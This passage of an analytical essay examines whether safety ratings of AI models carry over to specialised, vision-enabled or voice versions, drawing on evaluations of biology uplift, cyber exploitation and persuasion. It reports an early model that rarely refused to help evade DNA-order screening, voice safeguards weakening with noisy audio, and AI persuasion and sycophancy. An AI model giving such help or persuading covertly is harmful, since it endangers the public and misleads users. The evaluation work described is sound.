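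But a High label can also do harm, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI found in its tests that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and argued that broad access would let defenders repair systems before attackers got better tools. Strict safeguards on a model that doesn't need them would give defenders less time to do that. If *L* were only nine times *C*, the probability needed to justify a High label would rise to 10%. In biology, unneeded safeguards usually do less harm because most users never ask the questions they block.

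Reusing a High verdict can also go wrong if the developer reuses its judgement of the safeguards along with the label. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains a good example. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had also tested ChatGPT agent, found no distinct step up in the biological abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later general model. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions and lower on some other biology tests. On capability alone, keeping the High verdict was clearly right.

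But an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one important task. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, SecureBio asked the model to help get past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. It refused 2.1% of the requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time.

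Versions with the full production safeguards blocked all the requests throughout, so users would not have got this help just by asking. But one layer of protection was almost gone, which a team that checked only capability would have missed. That loss would have mattered if someone had bypassed the classifiers or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

The original Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was rated below High in AI self-improvement. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold in that area, although GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Someone who made a coding version of the September model between the two releases and reused its "below High" rating would have been training the model further in a relevant field just before its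 general successor crossed the threshold.

### How much further training can add

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing the model's weights for anyone to download. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that even these copies did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's High capability level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available to the public.

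Deliberately training a model in a dangerous field does not necessarily push it over a threshold, and a version of gpt-oss trained for a less dangerous use, such as office software, is very probably below High too.

The result applies only to gpt-oss and to training similar to what OpenAI tried. A stronger parent model starts closer to the threshold, and later training methods may add more capability. A similar study of GPT-5.2 would have been much more useful for judging the Codex models.

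GPT-6 Cyber provides newer but less clear evidence. According to Shao, OpenAI reports that it beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, so specialised training can still improve a model that is already Critical. Its gains over older models are more striking. Researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. In a July study, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for 166. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%.

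Neither comparison isolates the effect of security training. The first compares a specialised model with a general one from the previous generation, so it combines the improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 with any effect of specialisation. The second compares two specialised models and mainly reflects progress between generations. To measure the effect of the training, OpenAI would have to test GPT-6 Cyber and Astra side by side, with refusals removed from both.

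That comparison matters little for GPT-6 Cyber's label, which can't go any higher, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose parent model is just below High. If security training typically adds three points to a test score, Marlow Security is probably still below its threshold of 60. If it adds 15, Marlow Security scores 63, and the company has released a High model under a verdict that was correct for the parent model.

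## Whether sight and speech raise the help a model gives in a laboratory

Unlike specialised training, a camera or a microphone can't give a model new knowledge of biology. This suggests a simple argument for keeping a biology verdict when a developer adds sight or speech to Marlow, since the model has the same knowledge of pathogens as it had when people could only type to it.

The verdict depends on more than a model's knowledge, so the argument does not settle the matter. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the amount of help depends on the user as well as the model. Two products can contain the same knowledge and still differ in how much of it a beginner at a laboratory bench can use.

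### Why typed advice may not be enough

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI makes biological information easier for non-experts to get, but their limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers. Even professional researchers, who use AI a lot, seem to get less help from it in the lab, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

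To get typed help with a mistake, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, stop working, describe the problem and understand the answer. The first step may be the hardest, because a novice who thinks a ruined sample looks fine won't ask about it.

A photo makes a problem easier to describe, but the novice still has to suspect that something is wrong and take the picture. Speech lets the novice ask for help while their hands are busy. Only a live camera could let a model point out a mistake that the novice has missed. These features remove different obstacles, so a test of photo uploads is poor evidence about live video.

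Some trained scientists already want this kind of help. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), some imagine AI as an extra observer during busy experiments, and a cell biologist wanted to ask questions aloud without going to a computer. Their interest doesn't show that the help would work. A model that sees badly could do harm by "correcting" a step that the user had got right, and a novice would be the least able to notice the mistake.

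### What image-based tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the main test of whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work from images as well as text. SecureBio, which made the test, says it has 322 questions on the practical knowledge needed for virology laboratory work and excludes openly hazardous material.

Models had passed most experts on these questions by early 2025, when o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities (METR, 2026). A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model's score at about 54%. These scores are high for a test this hard. Experts scored 21.1% on the part that needs no images.

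That expert figure comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which left out 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the test because they needed images. The report warns readers not to treat this text-only result as a score on the whole benchmark, and the same caution applies to anyone reusing a text verdict. If the developer later added image input to the model, it would have no results for the 62% of the test that requires images.

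SecureBio scores models on both the full test and the text-only part. The difference between the two scores doesn't show how much sight helps, because the image questions may be harder or easier than the text-only ones. A better check would be to ask the same questions twice, once with the image and once with a novice's written description of it. If the model did much better with the image, the image would be giving it information that the description leaves out.

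The 350 unpublished virology questions that OpenAI gave deep research also come from SecureBio and use images. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced its own test, BioBasicsBench, in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data in 100 routine tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Its use of raw data makes BioBasicsBench a more realistic test of sight, but it still tests how an agent interprets evidence, and no beginner has to act on the answer.

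### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on beginners. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, using harmless materials. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their safety classifiers were off.

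Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

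Participants typed their prompts and could upload images, and their training before the trial covered the models' vision tools. About 40% of the AI group had no recorded image uploads, though the researchers couldn't track images given to Claude. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. This is weak evidence that images don't help, because the people who uploaded the most may have been having the most trouble. The trial had only two groups, so it could not separate the effect of images from that of text, and it did not test live video or spoken help separately.

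Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text does, and that novices might need new interfaces such as augmented reality. This only partly supports the argument for sight, because anyone can already watch a demonstration on YouTube. To improve on that, a live camera would have to allow feedback on the user's own work.

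One result also suggests that hands-on work is less of a barrier than many people assume. In the internet group, 55.3% managed to grow cells, as did 68.8% of the AI group. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor.

### How much of the failure was in the hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found it only partly true that the models in the trial knew enough and the novices failed for lack of manual skill. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task that began with a purely computational step.

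Only 29 people in the AI group had a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve of them finished the task, a success rate of about 41% for the hands-on part, and the other 17 failed. In the original analysis, 44 people seemed to have failed at the bench, because 56 appeared to have chosen the right materials and only 12 finished. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

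Better text advice alone would have prevented some of the failures, which weakens the case that novices need a model that can see. But sight could matter more as text advice improves, because a person needs both a good plan and the skill to carry it out.

Nobody has measured how a live camera affects hands-on success, but suppose it had raised the rate from 41% to 60%, an invented figure. In the AI group, 60 people got far enough to request materials.

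| | Successes without the camera | Successes with the camera | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 people have a workable plan, as in the trial | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| All 60 have a workable plan | 25 | 36 | 11 |

The same camera helps about twice as much when the advice is good. The numbers in the second row are probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the lab. Still, a developer who found little benefit from a camera with a 2025 model would have poor grounds for assuming the same about that model's successor.

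### Cameras and headsets at the bench

The closest thing to a comparison between text and richer forms of help is an informal one from Los Alamos National Laboratory. While designing a small study, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could use video, audio and text. The volunteers generally found it distracting and went back to text instructions, although the researchers had expected untrained people to prefer it. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press red buttons that the volunteers' equipment didn't have.

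The problem with equipment seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model. This is evidence against assuming that sight always helps. But the team changed the model as well as the modality and published no scores for the earlier set-up, and models' vision has improved since.

In the study, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The difference could easily be chance with groups this small, and staff helped people who got stuck. Some participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. A spoken assistant could make this problem better or worse.

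More recent systems look more promising. LabOS, from a team led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, streams video of an experiment from smart glasses to an AI model, which compares it with the written protocol and warns the wearer about mistakes. According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, junior scientists with one week of LabOS training got results on one procedure that were virtually indistinguishable from those of experts. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) presents APEX, a similar system with mixed-reality goggles.

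The LabOS result is hard to interpret. Le Cong, who said he couldn't tell the results apart, was one of the project's leaders. The wearers were junior scientists, who presumably had laboratory experience, and they had a correct protocol from the start. A week of practice with a printed copy of that protocol might also have closed much of the gap. The pilot does show that a live camera can follow real laboratory work closely enough to be useful, which the Los Alamos team had not found with its earlier set-up.

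No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to get help from the same model either through text or through a live camera and speech.

### When a text-only biology verdict is enough

Suppose the company behind Marlow wants to put a smaller model, Marlow Mini, into smart glasses with a live camera and spoken replies. Marlow Mini fell below High in biology on text tests. Whether that verdict also applies to the glasses depends on why the model fell below High.

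If Marlow Mini's plans are usually wrong, the glasses are unlikely to make it dangerous, since someone who follows a bad plan perfectly will still fail. In that case a text-only verdict is fairly good evidence, because text tests cover knowledge, planning and advice on problems that the user can describe. But if the testers found the written advice excellent and kept the model below High because novices couldn't carry it out, the company would need new evidence, because the glasses could help novices do so.

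It could get some of that evidence easily by running the image questions from the VCT, which would show whether Marlow Mini can interpret a clear picture of a failed experiment. A poor score would be reassuring for now, although a later model in the same glasses might do better. If Marlow Mini scored well, it would still be unclear whether it can spot mistakes in live video and whether beginners benefit when it does.

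Marlow's biology rating would probably stay the same, because it is already High. The same goes for many real models, including the whole GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats as High in biology. If these models gave novices more help, their safeguards would matter more, but their rating would not change. The Critical rating depends mostly on what experts could do, and neither the Los Alamos study nor the trial by Hong and colleagues included trained biologists. The gap in the evidence therefore matters most for models just below High, including cheap ones that a company might want to build into a wearable device.

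The missing experiment would give every participant the same model, the same harmless task and the same internet access. One group would type, another would type and send photos, and a third would have a live camera and spoken advice. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, recommends judging such systems by completion time, rework, first-pass quality and the wearer's workload rather than by how accurately they recognise what they see. Those measures would also help detect small differences between the groups. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few of the 153 participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The difference between two kinds of AI help may well be smaller than that, so a trial that counted only finished tasks would need far more people or a much easier task.

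## Whether persuasion scores from text apply to live voice

Persuasion is the only catastrophic-risk area in which OpenAI tested GPT-4o in speech as well as text. The company rated the model Medium in text and Low in voice, but it used different methods for the two ratings. The difference therefore doesn't establish that speech makes a model less persuasive, or that a low score in text is a safe guide to a voice version. Nearly all the large experiments since OpenAI's tests have used only one channel, so they don't compare speech with text directly.

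### What OpenAI measured in GPT-4o

For the text rating, OpenAI had GPT-4o write articles and hold typed conversations about selected political topics, then compared their effect on people's opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over OpenAI's preset threshold for Medium. At the time, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any area, so this result also made GPT-4o Medium overall.

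For the voice rating, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. Some listened to an audio clip and others had a live conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a person. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with people.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4o produced | Articles and typed conversations | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
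| Human comparison | Articles by professional writers | Audio clips by people, and conversations with people |
| Outcome | Opinions on selected political topics | Hypothetical party preference |
| Result | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | 78% of the human effect for clips, 65% for conversations |
| Rating | Medium, by a small margin | Low |

The biggest problem with applying the text scores to voice is that the human comparison differs. Testers compared GPT-4o's typed conversations with articles written by people, but compared its spoken conversations with people who could answer a listener's objections. Being able to answer helps a good deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), typed conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model.

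Suppose a professional article shifts opinion by 4 points and a conversation with a person shifts it by 10. An AI that shifts opinion by 5 points in text beats the article. If the same AI shifts it by 6.5 points in speech, it has 65% of the effect of the human conversation. The voice version would get a lower rating relative to humans, even though it changed people's minds more.

The outcomes measured also differ. Many people have supported the same party for years, so party preference is probably harder to shift than an opinion on one policy. A small effect on party preference could therefore be due to the outcome measured rather than to speech being less persuasive than text.

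When OpenAI surveyed the voice participants again a week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8% and the effect of the AI clips was −0.72%, slightly in the wrong direction. Participants heard clips supporting the opposite view only after this second survey, so those clips can't explain the fading. OpenAI's written results include no one-week figure for the human speakers or for text, so it is unclear whether the effect of AI speech fades unusually fast.

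The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o, speaking in 2024, was less persuasive than the people OpenAI compared it with. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in text, and it is weak evidence about any later voice model.

### What later experiments tested

AI has since become more persuasive in text than some very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. Several AI models argued for positions on British policy issues and shifted opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by about 8 points on the same issues, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

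The team also tested behaviour by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a typed conversation. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since much of their experience comes from talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more or less persuasive in speech, on video or face to face, and list this as a subject for future research.

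*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a mismatch like the one in OpenAI's study. On immigration, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person making an argument, while others had a typed conversation with an AI that could last more than eight minutes. This fairly compares a short campaign video with a chatbot, but it can't show whether speech itself makes an argument more or less persuasive.

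Other researchers have tested AI voices without a text group for comparison. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 people in Britain either to one of three kinds of spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism or to a control group that recorded their own opinions aloud. The conversations averaged about ten minutes. Participants rated their views from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far).

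GPT-4o moved people 0.96 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough when researchers told it to hold that view, and 0.38 points the other way when they told it to hold the opposite view. With no assigned view, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The researchers never told the model to persuade anyone, so a voice assistant can evidently change opinions without being asked to.

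The gap between the 0.96 points for speech, which is about 10 on a 100-point scale, and the 14 points that AI achieved in text does not show that speech is weaker. Drawing that conclusion would repeat the mistake with GPT-4o's two ratings. The topics were different, most of the models in the text experiments were newer, and those models were told to persuade by giving information.

Frantzi and colleagues also used a separate program to read GPT-4o's replies aloud, so their result applies best to a product like Marlow in a speech-to-text chain. It applies less well to Marlow Voice, which might also learn to vary its tone to suit the listener.

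In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers had AI agents argue about politics with 4,300 people by phone. Every agent used the same instructions, but some had a male-sounding voice and others a female-sounding one. The choice of voice made no overall difference to how persuasive the agents were, although female-sounding agents were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. A developer who scores only transcripts would miss that the same argument can be more or less persuasive depending on who seems to be making it.

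*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a control conversation in both text and audio. But people in the audio group could also read a transcript during the conversation, and there were only 24 of them, compared with 32 in the closest text group. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between them is about half a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect of many persuasive conversations.

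No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a large number of people to either hear or read the same AI's arguments. Frantzi and colleagues also describe the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents as sparse.

### Fewer facts per minute

The best reason to expect speech to be less persuasive than text is that it is slow. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI sent replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to send replies averaging 54 words.

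The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its effect fell by about 4 points, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more such claims were generally more persuasive.

These figures allow a rough estimate for speech. In Frantzi and colleagues' trial, the two speakers together spoke about 126 words a minute, which comes to about 1,770 words in 14 minutes, the median conversation length in the text experiments. The estimate assumes that the AI speaks half of those words, makes claims at a rate between those of the fast and slow typed versions, and gains as much persuasiveness from each extra claim as the typed versions did.

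| AI version | Words from the AI | Checkable claims | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, full speed | About 1,900 | About 37 | About 14 points |
| Typed, human length and speed | About 350 | About 12 | About 10 points |
| Spoken (estimate) | About 880 | About 21 | About 12 points |

On this estimate, the AI would lose about 2 of its 14 points by speaking instead of writing. The calculation assumes that the number of claims causes persuasion, which the experiments suggest but don't prove, and it leaves out all other differences between reading and listening. Still, the expected loss is small enough that a modest benefit from a pleasant voice would cancel it.

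*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, also suggests that an AI can say less without losing most of its effect. When told to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive, the AI wrote about half as much and very probably kept at least half of its effect. Telling it to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced the effect far more. A voice model that makes a few good points may therefore persuade nearly as well as a text model that makes many.

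Speech would change how an AI compares with people much more than it would change how persuasive the AI is. In text, the AI's main advantage is that it writes far faster than anyone can type, but in conversation a person and an AI talk at about the same speed. An AI could therefore lose most of its lead over people while still changing minds nearly as much. A rating based on a human comparison, like OpenAI's for GPT-4o, would then fall.

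The argument about facts also applies better to opinions than to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act politically. If Marlow Voice phones a help desk to obtain a password, it has to get one employee to act, and a long list of facts would probably not help. None of these experiments tested that kind of persuasion, so a low score on political opinions is little evidence of how well the model would do at it.

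### Tone, trust and the telephone

Speech could be more persuasive than text because a voice can sound confident, sympathetic or urgent. During OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, outside testers got the model to repeat false information aloud and produce conspiracy theories. Some worried that an emotional voice would make this content more convincing, though they did not measure the effect. OpenAI also warned that a human-like voice could make people trust the model's mistakes more.

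Listeners may also find it harder to check claims, because they have to interrupt or remember a claim for later, while a reader can stop and look it up. Even in text, people were poor at spotting falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a conversation partner's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

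People also reveal more when they speak. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) found that people who debated an AI aloud used more words, repeated themselves more, and expressed a wider range of ideas than those who typed. A persuasive AI could use this extra material to choose the argument most likely to work on that person. But a person who talks more also leaves the AI less time to argue, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

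Research on people persuading people suggests that richer channels than text may be only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations made no difference. AI voices might work differently, but there is no strong reason to assume that hearing an argument doubles its effect.

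The number of people who have a conversation with an AI may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. Suppose a campaign uses an AI to text 100,000 people, and 2% of them have a full conversation that shifts their views by an average of 14 points. The combined shift across those 2,000 people is 28,000 points. If a voice AI telephones the same number of people, and 6% stay on the line for a conversation that shifts their views by an average of only 10 points, the combined shift is 60,000 points. The total effect is about twice as large, although the voice model is less persuasive in each conversation.

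The response rates in this example are invented, and text might do better than voice in practice. US political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and many people don't answer calls from unknown numbers. The example shows only that a persuasion score per conversation omits much of what determines a product's influence.

A trial of covert persuasion supports the same point about reach. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation afterward. The abstract doesn't specify whether people typed or spoke, and the trial didn't compare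 text with voice.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

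That is reassuring about ordinary voice assistants, which also wait for the user to bring up a subject, but less so about voice models that customers can build into automated calling systems. A caller chooses the subject, and the person who answers has to hang up to avoid it. Many people would hang up, but some wouldn't, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many would listen to an AI long enough to change their minds.

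The effects of a single conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect in text had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading in OpenAI's voice study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that speech persuades poorly. Lasting influence may depend on repeated contact, so it matters whether people return to a voice assistant more often than to a text one.

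### Emotional reliance is a different outcome

OpenAI and MIT ran a large randomised trial comparing voice with text, but to study emotional well-being and reliance on ChatGPT rather than persuasion. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or an open choice.

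In the results published in 2025, people using the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those using text, but the advantage shrank among people who used ChatGPT heavily. The trial therefore does not clearly support the idea that a human-like voice makes people more dependent. Four weeks is also a short time for an attachment to develop, and people required to talk to a chatbot every day may not behave like those who choose to.

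The 2026 analysis found that emotional support from an AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen that support. This is a kind of influence, but very different from persuading someone to change their vote or reveal a password. A person can feel attached to a voice assistant and still reject its political views, or change their mind after one call with an AI they dislike.

Frantzi and colleagues' trial provides some direct evidence that how people feel about an AI can differ from how much it persuades them. They checked each conversation for sycophancy, meaning that the AI flattered people or avoided really challenging them. People whose conversations were sycophantic felt more in agreement with the AI and found it more convincing, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. This evidence is limited because at least 87% of the conversations in every group were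 sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison.

Emotional reliance may still affect persuasion indirectly, since someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day gives it more chances to influence them. OpenAI noticed early signs of attachment to GPT-4o, such as a tester telling it, "This is our last day together." GPT-Live-1's content-safety tests of emotional reliance are worthwhile, but a good result on them can't replace a persuasion test.

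### Who still assesses persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement doesn't specify which condition persuasion failed. The last is the most likely, because false beliefs usually spread over time and people can argue against them. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

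Some evidence supports this decision. The effects of single conversations fade within months, and covert persuasion by an ordinary chatbot seems weak. Most political persuasion is also legal and desirable, so it is hard to say at what score a model becomes dangerous.

Some effects of persuasion are hard to undo. A country can't easily rerun an election after discovering that an influence campaign changed the result. People who have changed their minds may resist attempts to change them back. And if a developer stops measuring persuasion because current models are not dangerous enough, it may not notice when a later model is.

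When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, it also lost the only part of its framework in which it had compared a speaking model with people. The Safety Advisory Group's later finding on GPT-Live-1 did not cover persuasion.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework again covers part of this subject, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference, and describes its approach as exploratory. The framework sets out three capability levels for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

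Monitoring makes sense for organised campaigns, because 10,000 nearly identical conversations about taxes from one account look suspicious even if each looks harmless alone. But a developer can't use monitoring to find out beforehand whether adding speech has made a model more persuasive. Relying on monitoring is also hard to reconcile with the EU Code's requirement to run evaluations in the modalities relevant to each risk, since speech is relevant to manipulation by a voice model.

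Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, an exploratory Critical Capability Level covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional severe harm. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the company relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replies in text. Unless the testers had those replies read aloud, the manipulation finding for Flash Live is based on people reading text.

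The argument that Flash Live is less capable in general is also weaker for manipulation than for cybersecurity. A model that reasons less well will probably construct worse arguments, but its voice and the speed of its replies don't depend on how well it reasons.

Government researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped run Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, but these were also in text. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a persuasion test of a live voice model since OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4o.

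Suppose the company behind Marlow has a limit of 20 points for the average shift in opinion after one conversation, and Marlow scored 6 in text. Speech would have to more than triple the effect for Marlow Voice to exceed the limit, and nothing in the research suggests a gain that large, so the company could reasonably carry over that part of the verdict. If Marlow had scored 17, a gain of less than a fifth would put Marlow Voice over the limit, and the company would need to test it in speech.

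Both scores would have to be shifts measured against a neutral conversation, on the same issues, because a score given as a percentage of a human speaker's effect can't answer the question. If the company plans to let customers connect Marlow Voice to the telephone network, even the score of 6 covers only what happens in a conversation, not how many people the product can draw into conversation.

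## Whether safety training holds when a request is spoken

When a parent model is rated High or Critical in any area, its verdict there depends on safeguards, and that verdict can carry over to a voice version only if the safeguards also work in speech. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Much of that training uses written examples, so a model that refuses a typed request might not refuse the same request spoken aloud.

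The best-known evidence that safety training holds in speech comes from GPT-4o. When OpenAI ran its written safety tests in speech as well, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers to 95% of typed requests and 93% of spoken ones. It avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech, so it had not stayed safe in speech simply by refusing more. OpenAI concluded that its safety training had carried over to audio.

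That is a reasonable reading, but the share of unsafe answers did rise from 5% to 7%. A difference that small could be chance unless the test had roughly a thousand requests or more. If it is real, it matters little for everyday content and rather more for a model whose verdict depends on several layers of protection, because small losses multiply. Suppose Marlow refuses 99% of dangerous biology requests in text and its filter stops 95% of the answers that get through. About 0.05% of requests succeed. If Marlow Voice refuses 97% and the filter stops only 80%, 0.6% succeed, which is twelve times as many. (Both figures are probably too low, since a request that gets past one layer has a better than average chance of getting past the next.)

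OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards were less robust with low-quality recordings, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, whether on purpose or by accident. It gave no rates. It also tested 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found that the model's safety behaviour did not vary between them. So in 2024 the speaker's accent seemed to matter less than sound quality, which the main test did not vary.

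### GPT-Live-1's scores

OpenAI published more detailed results for GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini. One set of prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share. OpenAI wrote the other set from its safety policies and converted it to speech. Each cell in the table gives the older Advanced Voice Mode model's score, then its replacement's score. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | User prompts, full model | User prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, full model | Synthetic prompts, mini |
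|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
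| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

Performance on illicit behaviour, the category closest to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, improved greatly. The two declines, on emotional reliance and sexual content, were not statistically significant.

The comparison favours the new models, though, because OpenAI built the user set around cases that the old models had handled badly and aimed the synthetic set at those models' weak areas. If two models each failed on 10% of all prompts, but mostly on different ones, the second would look far safer on a test made up of the first's failures, even though the two were equally safe overall. This selection makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. It casts less doubt on the new models' scores themselves, since 0.97 is a good result on prompts that a similar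 product handled badly. However, GPT-Live-1 may do worst on different prompts.

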